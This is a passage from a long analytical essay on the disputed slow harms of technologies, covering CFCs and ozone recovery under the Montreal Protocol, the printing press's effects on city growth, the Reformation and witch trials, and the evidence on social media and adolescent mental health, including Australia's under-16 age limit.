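The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which keeps nitrogen compounds out of the air, where they would bind the chlorine again. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone. Luisa and Mario Molina found the last part of the explanation in 1987. Where lone oxygen atoms are scarce, two chlorine monoxide molecules can join together, and sunlight then breaks up the pair and frees both chlorine atoms. Overall, the cycle turns two ozone molecules into three molecules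 of ordinary oxygen without needing lone oxygen atoms.

Chlorine from CFCs removes nearly all the ozone at some heights within weeks. The process requires extreme cold and then sunlight, so the ozone hole opens over Antarctica in the southern spring, thousands of kilometres from most of the people who used CFC spray cans.

### A treaty before the proof

In 1986 scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. Some meteorologists thought ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others suspected nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in solar activity. An expedition that Solomon led that year found far more active chlorine than normal, which counted heavily against both explanations. But many scientists were waiting for direct measurements from inside the vortex, so MIT News' *Study* slightly overstates the result when it says the expedition "quickly confirmed" that CFCs were the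 cause. Research aircraft flying from Chile took those measurements in August and September 1987. As the planes crossed into the hole, chlorine monoxide rose sharply and ozone dropped.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the Antarctic research flights were still under way. The negotiators had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their case because its cause was disputed, and relied instead on models of global ozone. The treaty was therefore based on a forecast of ozone loss. The size of the predicted loss had changed several times in a decade, and nobody had firmly established that any loss had occurred outside Antarctica.

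Perhaps because of this, its first version was modest. It required richer countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, gave poorer countries ten more years, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under those terms. But the treaty required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits in response. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. It helped that the chemical companies expected to have substitutes to sell. The treaty was close to what Collingridge recommended, a decision that people can correct as they learn. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, now says that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

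To estimate what the treaty prevented, researchers simulate a "world avoided" in which nobody regulates CFCs. In the best-known simulation, published in 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues let production grow by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated Earth had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Sunburning ultraviolet light in the northern summer more than doubled. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, so somebody monitoring only the tropics would have had little warning before it collapsed to almost nothing within five years. It collapsed because the air had become cold enough for the kind of chemical reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica.

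The simulation probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, because it assumes that governments would have done nothing as the damage grew. It is more reliable as a calculation of what unrestrained growth in CFCs would do, because it uses chemistry that scientists have since tested against the real ozone hole.

### How long the chlorine stays

Ending production did not remove the CFCs already in the air. This legacy stock (what remains after the source of a harm has stopped) declines at a rate that depends on each gas's atmospheric lifetime, the average time a molecule lasts before ultraviolet light destroys it. If τ is the lifetime and no more gas enters the air, the fraction left after t years is

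e^(−t/τ)

CFC-12, the most common CFC, has a lifetime of about 100 years, so e^(−0.5), or 61%, of it remains after 50 years. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 52 years, so 38% remains after the same period. Removing 90% takes about 230 years for CFC-12 and 120 for CFC-11.

These figures are somewhat optimistic for the real atmosphere, because emissions did not stop when production did. Old refrigerators and insulating foam still contain CFCs and leak them for decades. But the ozone layer can heal before all the chlorine is gone, since the hole appeared only once chlorine had passed a certain level. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak in about 2000 to their level before the hole, according to the UN World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

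### Proving that the layer is recovering

A slow recovery is as hard to detect as a slow harm because natural variation can hide both. Antarctic weather varies so much that a few years of higher ozone may not be a sign of recovery. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, therefore looked for a pattern instead of a single trend. They ran many simulations of the atmosphere: some with no change in human emissions, so that only natural variation remained; some with only greenhouse gases rising; and some with only ozone-depleting substances falling. In these simulations, falling chlorine restored ozone at particular heights in particular months. This pattern is the "fingerprint", and natural variation rarely produces it.

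They then compared the fingerprint with satellite measurements from 2005 onwards. The match grew clearer over time, and MIT News reports that after about 15 years of data the team could say with 95% confidence that natural variation did not explain it. Wang and colleagues found that the chlorine itself had made ozone vary more from one southern spring to the next, which contributed to the delay in detecting the recovery.

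The 95% confidence result is dated to 2018, 31 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed and 22 years after rich countries stopped producing CFCs. Anyone who had demanded statistical proof that the treaty worked before tightening it would have waited until the CFC phase-out was over.

The last two years show how much the ozone hole varies from year to year. In September 2026, WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. NOAA ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States, and its greatest extent was about 90% of the record set in 2000.

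Neither year is much evidence about chlorine, which hardly changed between them. NOAA's scientists attribute the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong and wide polar vortex, which weather systems from below were too weak to disturb. Paul Newman estimates that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The atmospheric scientist Suzanne Paulson told Kovac (2026), in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, that the hole was healing more slowly than scientists had predicted and that "we haven't really seen major improvements". Her remark, published three days before the 2026 hole reached its greatest extent, is compatible with the fingerprint result. Wang and colleagues established that a recovery caused by falling chlorine has begun, but it could still be small so far.

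### When the hole should close

The treaty's scientific panel publishes an assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. The full text of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to its home page, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists still considered the layer on track to recover later this century. Solomon thinks the first year without an ozone hole might come around 2035.

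Ozone readings at Halley were already falling in the 1970s, so a return to the 1980 baseline would nearly, but not fully, restore the ozone layer to its state before CFCs.

An exemption in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery. Factories may still use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that the practice would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found both assumptions wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. Reimann and colleagues calculate that, at current rates, these emissions would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven), to about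 2073.

Without the seven-year delay, the date would be 2066 instead of 2073, which still does not match the assessment's 2040 for the same part of the world. Most likely, Reimann and colleagues were dating the return of chlorine to its 1980 level, whereas 2040 is the date for ozone. Ozone can return to its 1980 level first because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The seven-year delay is therefore more informative than the date.

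### Catching a breach from the air

Evidence of the Protocol's most serious known violation emerged in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. Countries were reporting almost no production, but the measurements implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Old foam was unlikely to explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

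Investigators from an environmental group soon found foam manufacturers in China who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of the factories, to trace 40% to 60% of the rise in global emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

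The episode is good evidence that monitoring can enforce a treaty when official reports are false, but its success also depended on luck. The rise went on for about five years before anyone published it, and researchers could trace much of it only because two suitable stations happened to be nearby. They never firmly located the rest because large parts of the world have no station close enough. The Ozone Secretariat describes a similar gap today between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls.

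The network that monitors the ozone layer is nonetheless shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing ground stations. The Earth & I, a magazine, lists NASA's plan to end its Aura satellite mission among current concerns. Wang and colleagues used data from Aura's instruments to detect the recovery. In November 2026 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali and discussed new stations for measuring the controlled gases, particularly in the global South. They acknowledged the matter's importance but could not agree on terms for the host countries, and adopted no decision.

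## The printing press and its disputed long-run effects

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz around 1450. Within fifty years printers had set up presses in about 200 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Historians have linked printing to the growth of trade, the Protestant Reformation, modern science and the persecution of witches, but after five centuries they still disagree about how much it contributed to each.

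One difficulty is that nobody can measure people's exposure to print the way a blood test measures how much lead a child has absorbed. Even the number of books printed by 1500 is uncertain. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, gives nearly eight million, and *What is an Incunabulum?* gives about 20 million. Either number would be a poor guide to exposure, because people lent books, read pamphlets aloud to neighbours who could not read, and owned volumes they never opened.

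### What people feared at the time

In the 1470s Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar in Venice, urged the city's ruler to act against printers. He complained that they sold texts full of errors, corrupted the young with cheap love poetry and put scribes out of work. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 and had it printed two years later. In it he told monks to keep copying by hand. He thought copying was good for the soul, and that writing on parchment would last a thousand years while a printed paper book might last two hundred.

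Later critics worried that there were too many books. The Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained in 1545 of their harmful abundance, and in 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that their growing number would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome.

Trithemius was wrong about paper, since many books from the 1450s are still in good condition. Baillet's warning was a false alarm, and Newton published his *Principia* two years after it. Filippo had a point about errors. A London Bible of 1631 left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the press repeated the mistake across the edition. The abundance of books was real too, but scholars and printers coped with it through tools such as indexes, page numbers and catalogues, including the one in which Gessner made his complaint.

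Church authorities made a better forecast. In 1485 the Archbishop of Mainz ordered that scholars approve German translations before anyone printed them, because he feared that ordinary readers would misunderstand religious texts. In 1517 Martin Luther began the Reformation, and his followers spread it with German pamphlets. But none of these critics foresaw that printing might help spread witch trials.

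### Did presses make cities grow?

Economists had found no effect of printing on national productivity or income, so *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared cities. It used population in place of income because few records of city incomes survive. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, usually through successful trade.

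Between 1500 and 1600, the 135 cities that already had presses grew by 20 percentage points more than the 319 that did not. The gap was about the same after Dittmar adjusted for size, ports, rivers, universities and other differences. The two groups had grown at similar rates in the previous century. Dittmar argues that printed textbooks caused the faster growth by teaching merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping. Books were heavy and expensive to transport, so people in printing cities gained the most.

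The comparison could still mislead, because printers chose where to settle, and a promising city might have attracted both printers and migrants. To separate the effect of the press from that of a city's prospects, Dittmar used distance from Mainz. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, with no known printed account before 1540, and printers trained in Mainz took it to other cities. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to have a press by 1500 than a similar city farther away. If distance from Mainz affected growth in no other way, it worked like a lottery that gave presses to some cities. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable.

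In Dittmar's data, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 4 percentage points and its growth over the next century by about 2%. If the missing presses explain all of the lost growth, the effect of one press on a city's growth is 2% divided by 0.04, or about 50%. Using unrounded figures and allowing for compounding, Dittmar estimates 78 percentage points.

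Dividing by such a small number also magnifies mistakes. If half of that 2% had another cause, the true effect would be half as large. The statistical margin of error is wide too, from almost no effect to a city three times the size it would otherwise have been.

Dittmar found that distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing, and that distances from five other cities, including Paris and Venice, gave no significant result. But Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts that distance still limited access to printing in 1500, because more than 120 cities had presses by 1480. Neighbouring cities also tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost any place may seem to matter. Zhao tested this on a related claim, that cities near Luther's Wittenberg were more likely to become Protestant. When Zhao replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, 24 gave statistically significant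 results. By the same method, cities closer to Rome were also more likely to become Protestant.

Zhao did not repeat that test for Mainz, so the test weakens Dittmar's estimate but does not refute it. Rubin's result is a more direct problem, because Dittmar's estimate depends on a link between distance from Mainz and growth in the sixteenth century, and Rubin found no such link in a different sample of cities. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, later used a different kind of accident, the premature deaths of printers.

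Even in the 2011 data, the benefit was very uneven. In the sample of cities with continuous population records, ports with presses grew far faster than other ports, but there were only 16 of them. Among cities without ports, the advantage of having a press was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Did presses spread the Reformation?

Rubin used the same distance from Mainz to study religion. Luther called printing God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace", and his supporters produced cheap, easily hidden pamphlets of about eight pages. Rubin recorded which cities had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. A press raised the chance that a city was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The published version, Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014), puts the effect in 1600 at at least 29 points.

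These figures depend heavily on the method. In the raw data, cities with presses were less likely to turn Protestant. After Rubin adjusted for size, the presence of a bishop, distance from Wittenberg and other differences, but before using distance from Mainz as an instrument, a press added 9.4 points in 1560 and 11 in 1600. It had no detectable effect in 1530, when the pamphlets should have mattered most. Rubin argues that early presses tended to go to strongly Catholic cities because the Church was one of the printers' best customers, and that this hid their effect. That is plausible, but a flaw in the instrument could also have produced the larger figures. An alternative calculation in Rubin's appendix gave weaker results and, for 1600, a negative one that was not statistically significant.

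Printing very probably helped the Reformation. Zhao reports that printers in five cities, one as far away as Basel, had published Luther's writings within about two months of his first protest. It is much less certain how many cities would have stayed Catholic without presses.

### The witch-hunters' handbook

European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750, and executed about 45,000 of them. In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) argue that printing helped spread the trials. Belief in witchcraft was much older, and theologians had already developed the idea that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy. In 1487 the friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), which combined that idea with practical advice for judges and defended the use of torture and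 hearsay. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions of it, while most books of the time had only one.

Doten-Snitker and colleagues studied what preceded the first witch trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1650. When the number of editions printed in the previous ten years rose from about one to about three, the odds of a first trial rose by 30%. In an average year only about one city in a thousand held its first trial, so the added risk to any one city was small.

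The main weakness is that this count of editions is the same for every city in a given year. The analysis can therefore show that trials began more often in periods when printers were issuing the book, but anything else that rose and fell in the same periods could explain the pattern. If the book was responsible, we might expect cities near the printers to have started earlier. The team found no sign of this, and they reply that books travel well. That is in tension with Dittmar's argument that the benefits of printing stayed local because books travelled badly, though convincing a magistrate might have taken only one copy, far fewer than a city of merchants needed.

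Printers may also have reissued the book because witch-hunting was already spreading. Doten-Snitker and colleagues respond that only five of the nine printing cities held trials themselves. But printers could sell to customers elsewhere. I think the study is reasonable evidence that the book contributed to witch-hunting, but weak evidence of how much. The team calls the association modest, and found a stronger one with trials in nearby cities.

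### Eisenstein and Johns

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) gives the best-known account of why printing mattered. Scribes introduced new mistakes with each copy, so knowledge tended to decay as it spread. Printing produced hundreds of nearly identical copies, so astronomers in different countries could check the same table, report its errors and expect a better edition. Eisenstein called this property fixity and argued that knowledge could accumulate because the press both preserved texts and spread them.

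Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were much less reliable than Eisenstein had claimed. Printers made corrections partway through a run, so copies of one edition differed, and they pirated each other's work. Galileo published his telescope discoveries in 1610, and within months a Frankfurt printer had issued an unauthorised edition with crude pictures. Readers could not trust a book merely because it was printed. Over generations, printers' guilds, scientific societies and individual booksellers built that trust by policing piracy and vouching for texts. Johns therefore attributes the fixity of printed texts to people's efforts rather than, as Eisenstein largely does, to the press itself.

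The dispute affects how much credit or blame the press deserves. If Eisenstein is right, societies that adopt the press should change in broadly similar ways, whereas Johns's account implies that the results should depend on who controls it and which institutions grow up around it. Printers in East Asia used movable type centuries before Gutenberg without a comparable religious upheaval, which gives Johns some support, although differences in writing systems complicate the comparison.

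The witch trials also suggest that institutions mattered. Cities in the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance run largely by merchants, had less than a fifth of other cities' odds of starting trials, while self-governing imperial cities had nearly five times the odds. Geography may explain some of this, because Hanseatic cities were generally farther from where the *Malleus* was printed. Printers also published attacks on witch-hunting, including a famous one by the Jesuit Friedrich Spee in 1631.

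The press may still have contributed to deaths in the witch trials, since without it Kramer's book would probably have reached far fewer judges. But judges had to decide to use the book, and reforming the courts might have prevented more deaths than banning presses.

### What control cost

In England, the government relied on licensing, which required censors to approve books before publication. From 1586, the law also confined almost all printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge. Parliament let the system lapse for good in 1695, after which newspapers and provincial presses multiplied. Licensing had silenced some critics and let a small group of London printers keep prices high. But their guild, the Stationers' Company, also kept a register of who owned each text, one of the institutions Johns credits with making print trustworthy.

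The Catholic Church issued its first Roman Index of Prohibited Books in 1559 and abolished the Index in 1966. In 1616, 73 years after Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth was published, the Church suspended it until censors could correct it, and his name stayed on the Index until 1835. Catholic astronomers could still obtain the book, but defending its main idea became dangerous. Prior approval was also a poor filter for harm. The first edition of the *Malleus* carried a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne.

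The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of the harm done by adopting printing late. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by about 1500, but Ibrahim Müteferrika did not open the first press for books in Ottoman Turkish until the 1720s. Earlier historians blamed bans by two sultans, in 1485 and 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that the evidence for these bans is weak and rests largely on stories told by European writers. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin proposed in 2012 that the sultans had a motive to restrict printing because they relied on religious scholars for legitimacy, and mass printing would have weakened those scholars. Other historians think that few readers wanted printed books, and Müteferrika did struggle to sell his.

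If the sultans suppressed a strong demand for printing, the delay deprived their subjects of cheaper books for more than two centuries. If demand was weak, earlier permission to print would have changed little.

### Lessons for the Internet

In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Dewar (1998) argued that printing was the first technology that let one person communicate with many, and that networked computers were the first that let many communicate with many. The main effects of printing were unintended and took more than a century to become clear. Dewar therefore expected the Internet's effects to be large, mostly unintended and unclear for decades, and concluded that governments should leave it unregulated and take an experimental approach to policy.

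Dewar called this "speculation of the highest order". The essay deliberately made a conservative estimate that 30% of American households would be online by 2010, but the actual figure was about 70%. Its general warning about unintended effects was sensible. In *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, Dewar and Ang also found Eisenstein's work useful for thinking about policy under serious uncertainty.

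The recommendation against regulation is much weaker. Unintended effects can be good or bad, so expecting them is no reason to leave a technology alone. An experimental approach would presumably include trying some rules and dropping those that failed, which is hard to do if the Internet must stay unregulated. Dewar argues from history that societies that regulated printing suffered for it and still do. England fits this poorly, since it licensed printing for most of the period before 1695 and then became the first industrial country. The Ottoman case fits better, but only if restrictions caused the delay. Dewar also relied heavily on Eisenstein, but if Johns is right, the history of printing is partly one of people making rules that let readers trust books.

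### When to judge, and whose losses to count

The verdict on printing also depends on when it is made. In 1500 an observer would have seen mainly cheaper books. In 1630, when religious war was devastating Germany and courts in Würzburg and Bamberg were conducting mass witch trials, an observer could reasonably have thought that printing had done more harm than good. By 1700 witch trials were in decline and Newton's work was in print.

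Dittmar's data show the same problem. Cities with early presses had a raw growth advantage of 20 percentage points by 1600 but only 7 by 1800, although a substantial advantage remained after adjusting for other differences between cities. In Germany, these cities were 4 points ahead by 1600 and 18 points behind by 1800. Dittmar attributes the German reversal to the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), but points out that printing had helped to spread the religious division behind the war. Adjusting for the war may therefore remove one of the harms of printing from the calculation.

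Judging the press at a later date tends to favour it, because benefits such as literacy keep accumulating, while the number of people executed for witchcraft stopped rising long ago. There is also no unexposed comparison group. All three studies compare European cities with one another, at a time when books and ideas moved between them, so none can show what Europe would have been like without printing.

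People also disagreed about what counted as a loss. First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* notes that sixteenth-century Protestants regarded printing as a gift from God, but the conversions it encouraged were a catastrophe to a Catholic bishop. An economist can count both a press that trained merchants and a press that printed the *Malleus* as contributing to a city's growth, but the people courts executed for witchcraft received none of the later benefits.

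## Social media: two decades of use and a disputed verdict

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004, and about five billion people now use social media. The first teenagers to grow up with it are in their thirties, so a slow harm to adolescents has had time to appear. Researchers still disagree about whether it has, and they have few unexposed children left to study. A survey for the Australian government found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

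In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the best-known case for harm, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. His most prominent critics are the psychologist Candice Odgers, of the University of California, Irvine, and Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who study technology and well-being at Cambridge and Oxford. They say the evidence is too weak for so large a claim, though they do not say that social media is safe. They are wary partly because earlier generations panicked over radio and television.

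### Timing

The share of American teenagers who reported an episode of major depression in the past year more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, with most of the rise after 2012. Most teenagers got smartphones during those years, and Instagram became popular. Haidt points to similar rises in Britain, Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries, and argues that no rival explanation fits all of them. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, came too early, and American unemployment was falling while depression rose.

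Odgers replies that many other things changed in the same years, and that Haidt gives too little attention to economic hardship, violence and the opioid crisis. Some of the American rise may also come from better detection. From 2011, official guidance encouraged doctors to screen teenage girls for depression every year, and hospitals later changed how they recorded self-harm. These changes could have inflated the hospital figures, but they can't explain why more teenagers died by suicide.

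Przybylski and Matti Vuorre tested the timing argument in 72 countries, comparing the spread of Facebook between 2008 and 2019 with the well-being of nearly a million people. They found no sign of widespread harm. But their data included no one under 15 and grouped everyone from 15 to 34 together, so harm confined to 12-year-old girls would hardly have shown up.

### Correlation

Haidt cites British figures in which girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent none. Orben and Przybylski (2019), by contrast, analyzed surveys of about 355,000 British and American adolescents in thousands of defensible ways. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and that eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being.

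Haidt, Jean Twenge and colleagues objected that this analysis mixed social media with television and girls with boys. When they reanalysed the same surveys looking only at girls' social media use, they found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which explain about 2% to 4% of the variation.

A small explained share can still go with a large difference in risk, as it did for lung cancer deaths in the Whitehall study. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and the worst-off 15% of girls count as depressed. About 20% of girls whose social media use is one standard deviation above average would then be depressed, compared with about 10% of girls one standard deviation below. Both camps can therefore be right when one calls the correlation trivial and the other reports a near doubling of risk in the same data.

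Neither number shows what causes what. Odgers argues that studies that follow children over time mostly suggest that those who already have problems use social media more, or differently. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) found some evidence for both directions among 17,000 young people in Britain. Girls who used social media more than usual at 11 to 13 were slightly less satisfied with life a year later, as were boys at 14 to 15, and both sexes at 19. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use the following year. This study probably helps Haidt's case more than any other result from his critics, because it suggests that age matters.

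*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also found that starting age was the strongest predictor of symptoms, in a survey of 365 Australians with an average age of about 13. Children who started using social media younger reported more symptoms, and starting age explained 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression. However, the team questioned each child only once. Anxious children may start earlier, or families that allow early use may differ in other ways.

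### Experiments

The best evidence for a causal effect comes from Facebook's early expansion. Facebook admitted American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) matched the dates of access to more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it.

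Researchers who studied Facebook's early spread through colleges found that access to the site worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. They estimated that this was about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Facebook admitted selective colleges first, but this would bias the result only if mental health was already deteriorating faster at those colleges, and the researchers found no sign of that. A bigger limitation is that the students were adults using a website with no like button and, for most of the period, no news feed. The result is good evidence that social media can harm mental health, but it is weak evidence of what a video app does to a 12-year-old.

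Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) recruited about 1,700 American adults who were willing to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so. Leaving freed about an hour a day and raised self-reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Those who left also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy. They still used Facebook less after the payments ended.

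A larger team, including Allcott and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Some stayed away for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Among women under 25, the Instagram figure was about 0.11, but that came from an exploratory analysis of subgroups, which is more likely to produce a chance result. Everyone in these trials knew whether they had quit, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

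Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 similar experiments and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that the pool included very short experiments, and that heavy users may feel worse for the first few days, as people do when they give up a drug. They think the experiments lasting several weeks show a clearer benefit. Their criticism of the average is fair, but the two largest trials lasted for weeks and still found small effects.

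### Mechanism, and the trouble with testing one person

Haidt proposes that phones and social media could do harm by taking time from friends and sleep, interrupting attention, encouraging compulsive use, and leading girls in particular to compare themselves with flattering pictures of others. Braghieri and colleagues found some support for the role of comparison, since Facebook did the most harm to the students most likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus.

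His critics accept that such things happen to some children, but doubt that they are an epidemic. Social media also helps isolated teenagers find company. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) conclude in their review, *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, that the evidence does not support a simple screen-time model. They think risk depends more on how vulnerable the adolescent is and on harmful or algorithmically promoted content than on screen time.

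Haidt also argues that much of the harm is collective. Once most of a class socialises on Instagram, a child who puts down the phone finds nobody in the park. If this is right, the experiments above were bound to miss much of the effect, for a reason that a simple model makes clear. Let x be a child's own use of social media, X the average use among classmates, and W the child's well-being:

W = a + bx + cX

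When a researcher pays one child to quit social media, the class's average use barely changes, so the experiment measures only the effect of the child's own use. When the whole class quits, the result also includes the effect of classmates' use. Suppose a child's own full use raises their well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, while full use across the class lowers it by 0.3. A child who quits alone loses 0.1, because friends are still making plans online, so a researcher testing children one at a time would conclude that social media was good for them. But if the whole class quits, each child gains 0.2.

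Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students use social media platforms they would prefer nobody at their college used. They asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and the average answer was $59. But the students would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave together. For Instagram, they would need $47 to leave alone and would pay $10 to have everyone leave. These figures measure preferences rather than mental health, but it is unusual for people to be willing to pay to remove a product they use daily.

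A few weeks is also too short to test damage that builds up over years of childhood. For both reasons, small effects in short trials do not refute Haidt. But neither reason is evidence for his view, because c could just as well be positive if children benefit from having friends online. The Facebook expansion comes closest to testing b + c, since it reached whole campuses at once. Its effect, 0.085, is about the same size as the one Allcott and colleagues found when individuals quit. This gives no sign of a large peer effect, although the two teams studied different versions of Facebook and measured different outcomes.

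### What the companies knew

The platforms could run better tests, since they can switch a feature on or off for a whole school. Outsiders have learned about the platforms' internal research mainly through leaks and lawsuits.

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied before leaving. One internal slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The company pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems its researchers asked about, including loneliness and anxiety, struggling girls more often said Instagram helped than hurt. The research surveyed what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect on them, so it could not establish the effect itself. But it gave the company reason to investigate at least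 two years before the public found out.

Court filings made public in November 2025 described a more informative project, in which Meta's researchers asked people in about 2020 to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results and later said that the method was flawed. One-week trials do have the weaknesses described above, and Allcott and colleagues had already published a similar result from a longer trial, so the missing study would have changed scientific understanding only a little. Withholding it did more damage to trust, because outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's other unpublished work is equally unsurprising.

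### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk fines of about A$50 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Unlike a deactivation trial, the law is supposed to change a whole peer group at once. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (2026) describes a study by Bilston's team that uses the law as a natural experiment and will question adolescents four times.

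So far the law has changed children's use of social media too little to test whether that use harms them. The first official evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, since children can watch many videos without logging in or borrow somebody else's account.

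Most of the children who kept accounts needed little deception to do so. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said that one had guessed it wrongly. 37% had listed their age as 16 or over.

The regulator found little or no change in well-being, offline activities or problematic use. We can infer almost nothing from this about whether social media is harmful. If giving it up improved a child's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, and an extra 4.4% of children gave it up, average well-being would rise by 0.0044 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. The survey also has no comparison group of children not covered by the law, so any change could be due to the time of year or the children growing older.

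The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. If Haidt is right about peer groups, these beliefs should shift before well-being does, so they could be an early sign of improvement. Less encouragingly, the share of parents unaware of their child's recent use rose from 23% to 33%. Some children may have begun to hide it.

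In a smaller study, researchers at the University of Newcastle also found that use has hardly fallen. They followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and after three months more than 85% of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, to whom the law does not apply. If use among the younger teenagers would also have risen without the law, the law may have had a little more effect than the raw figures suggest.

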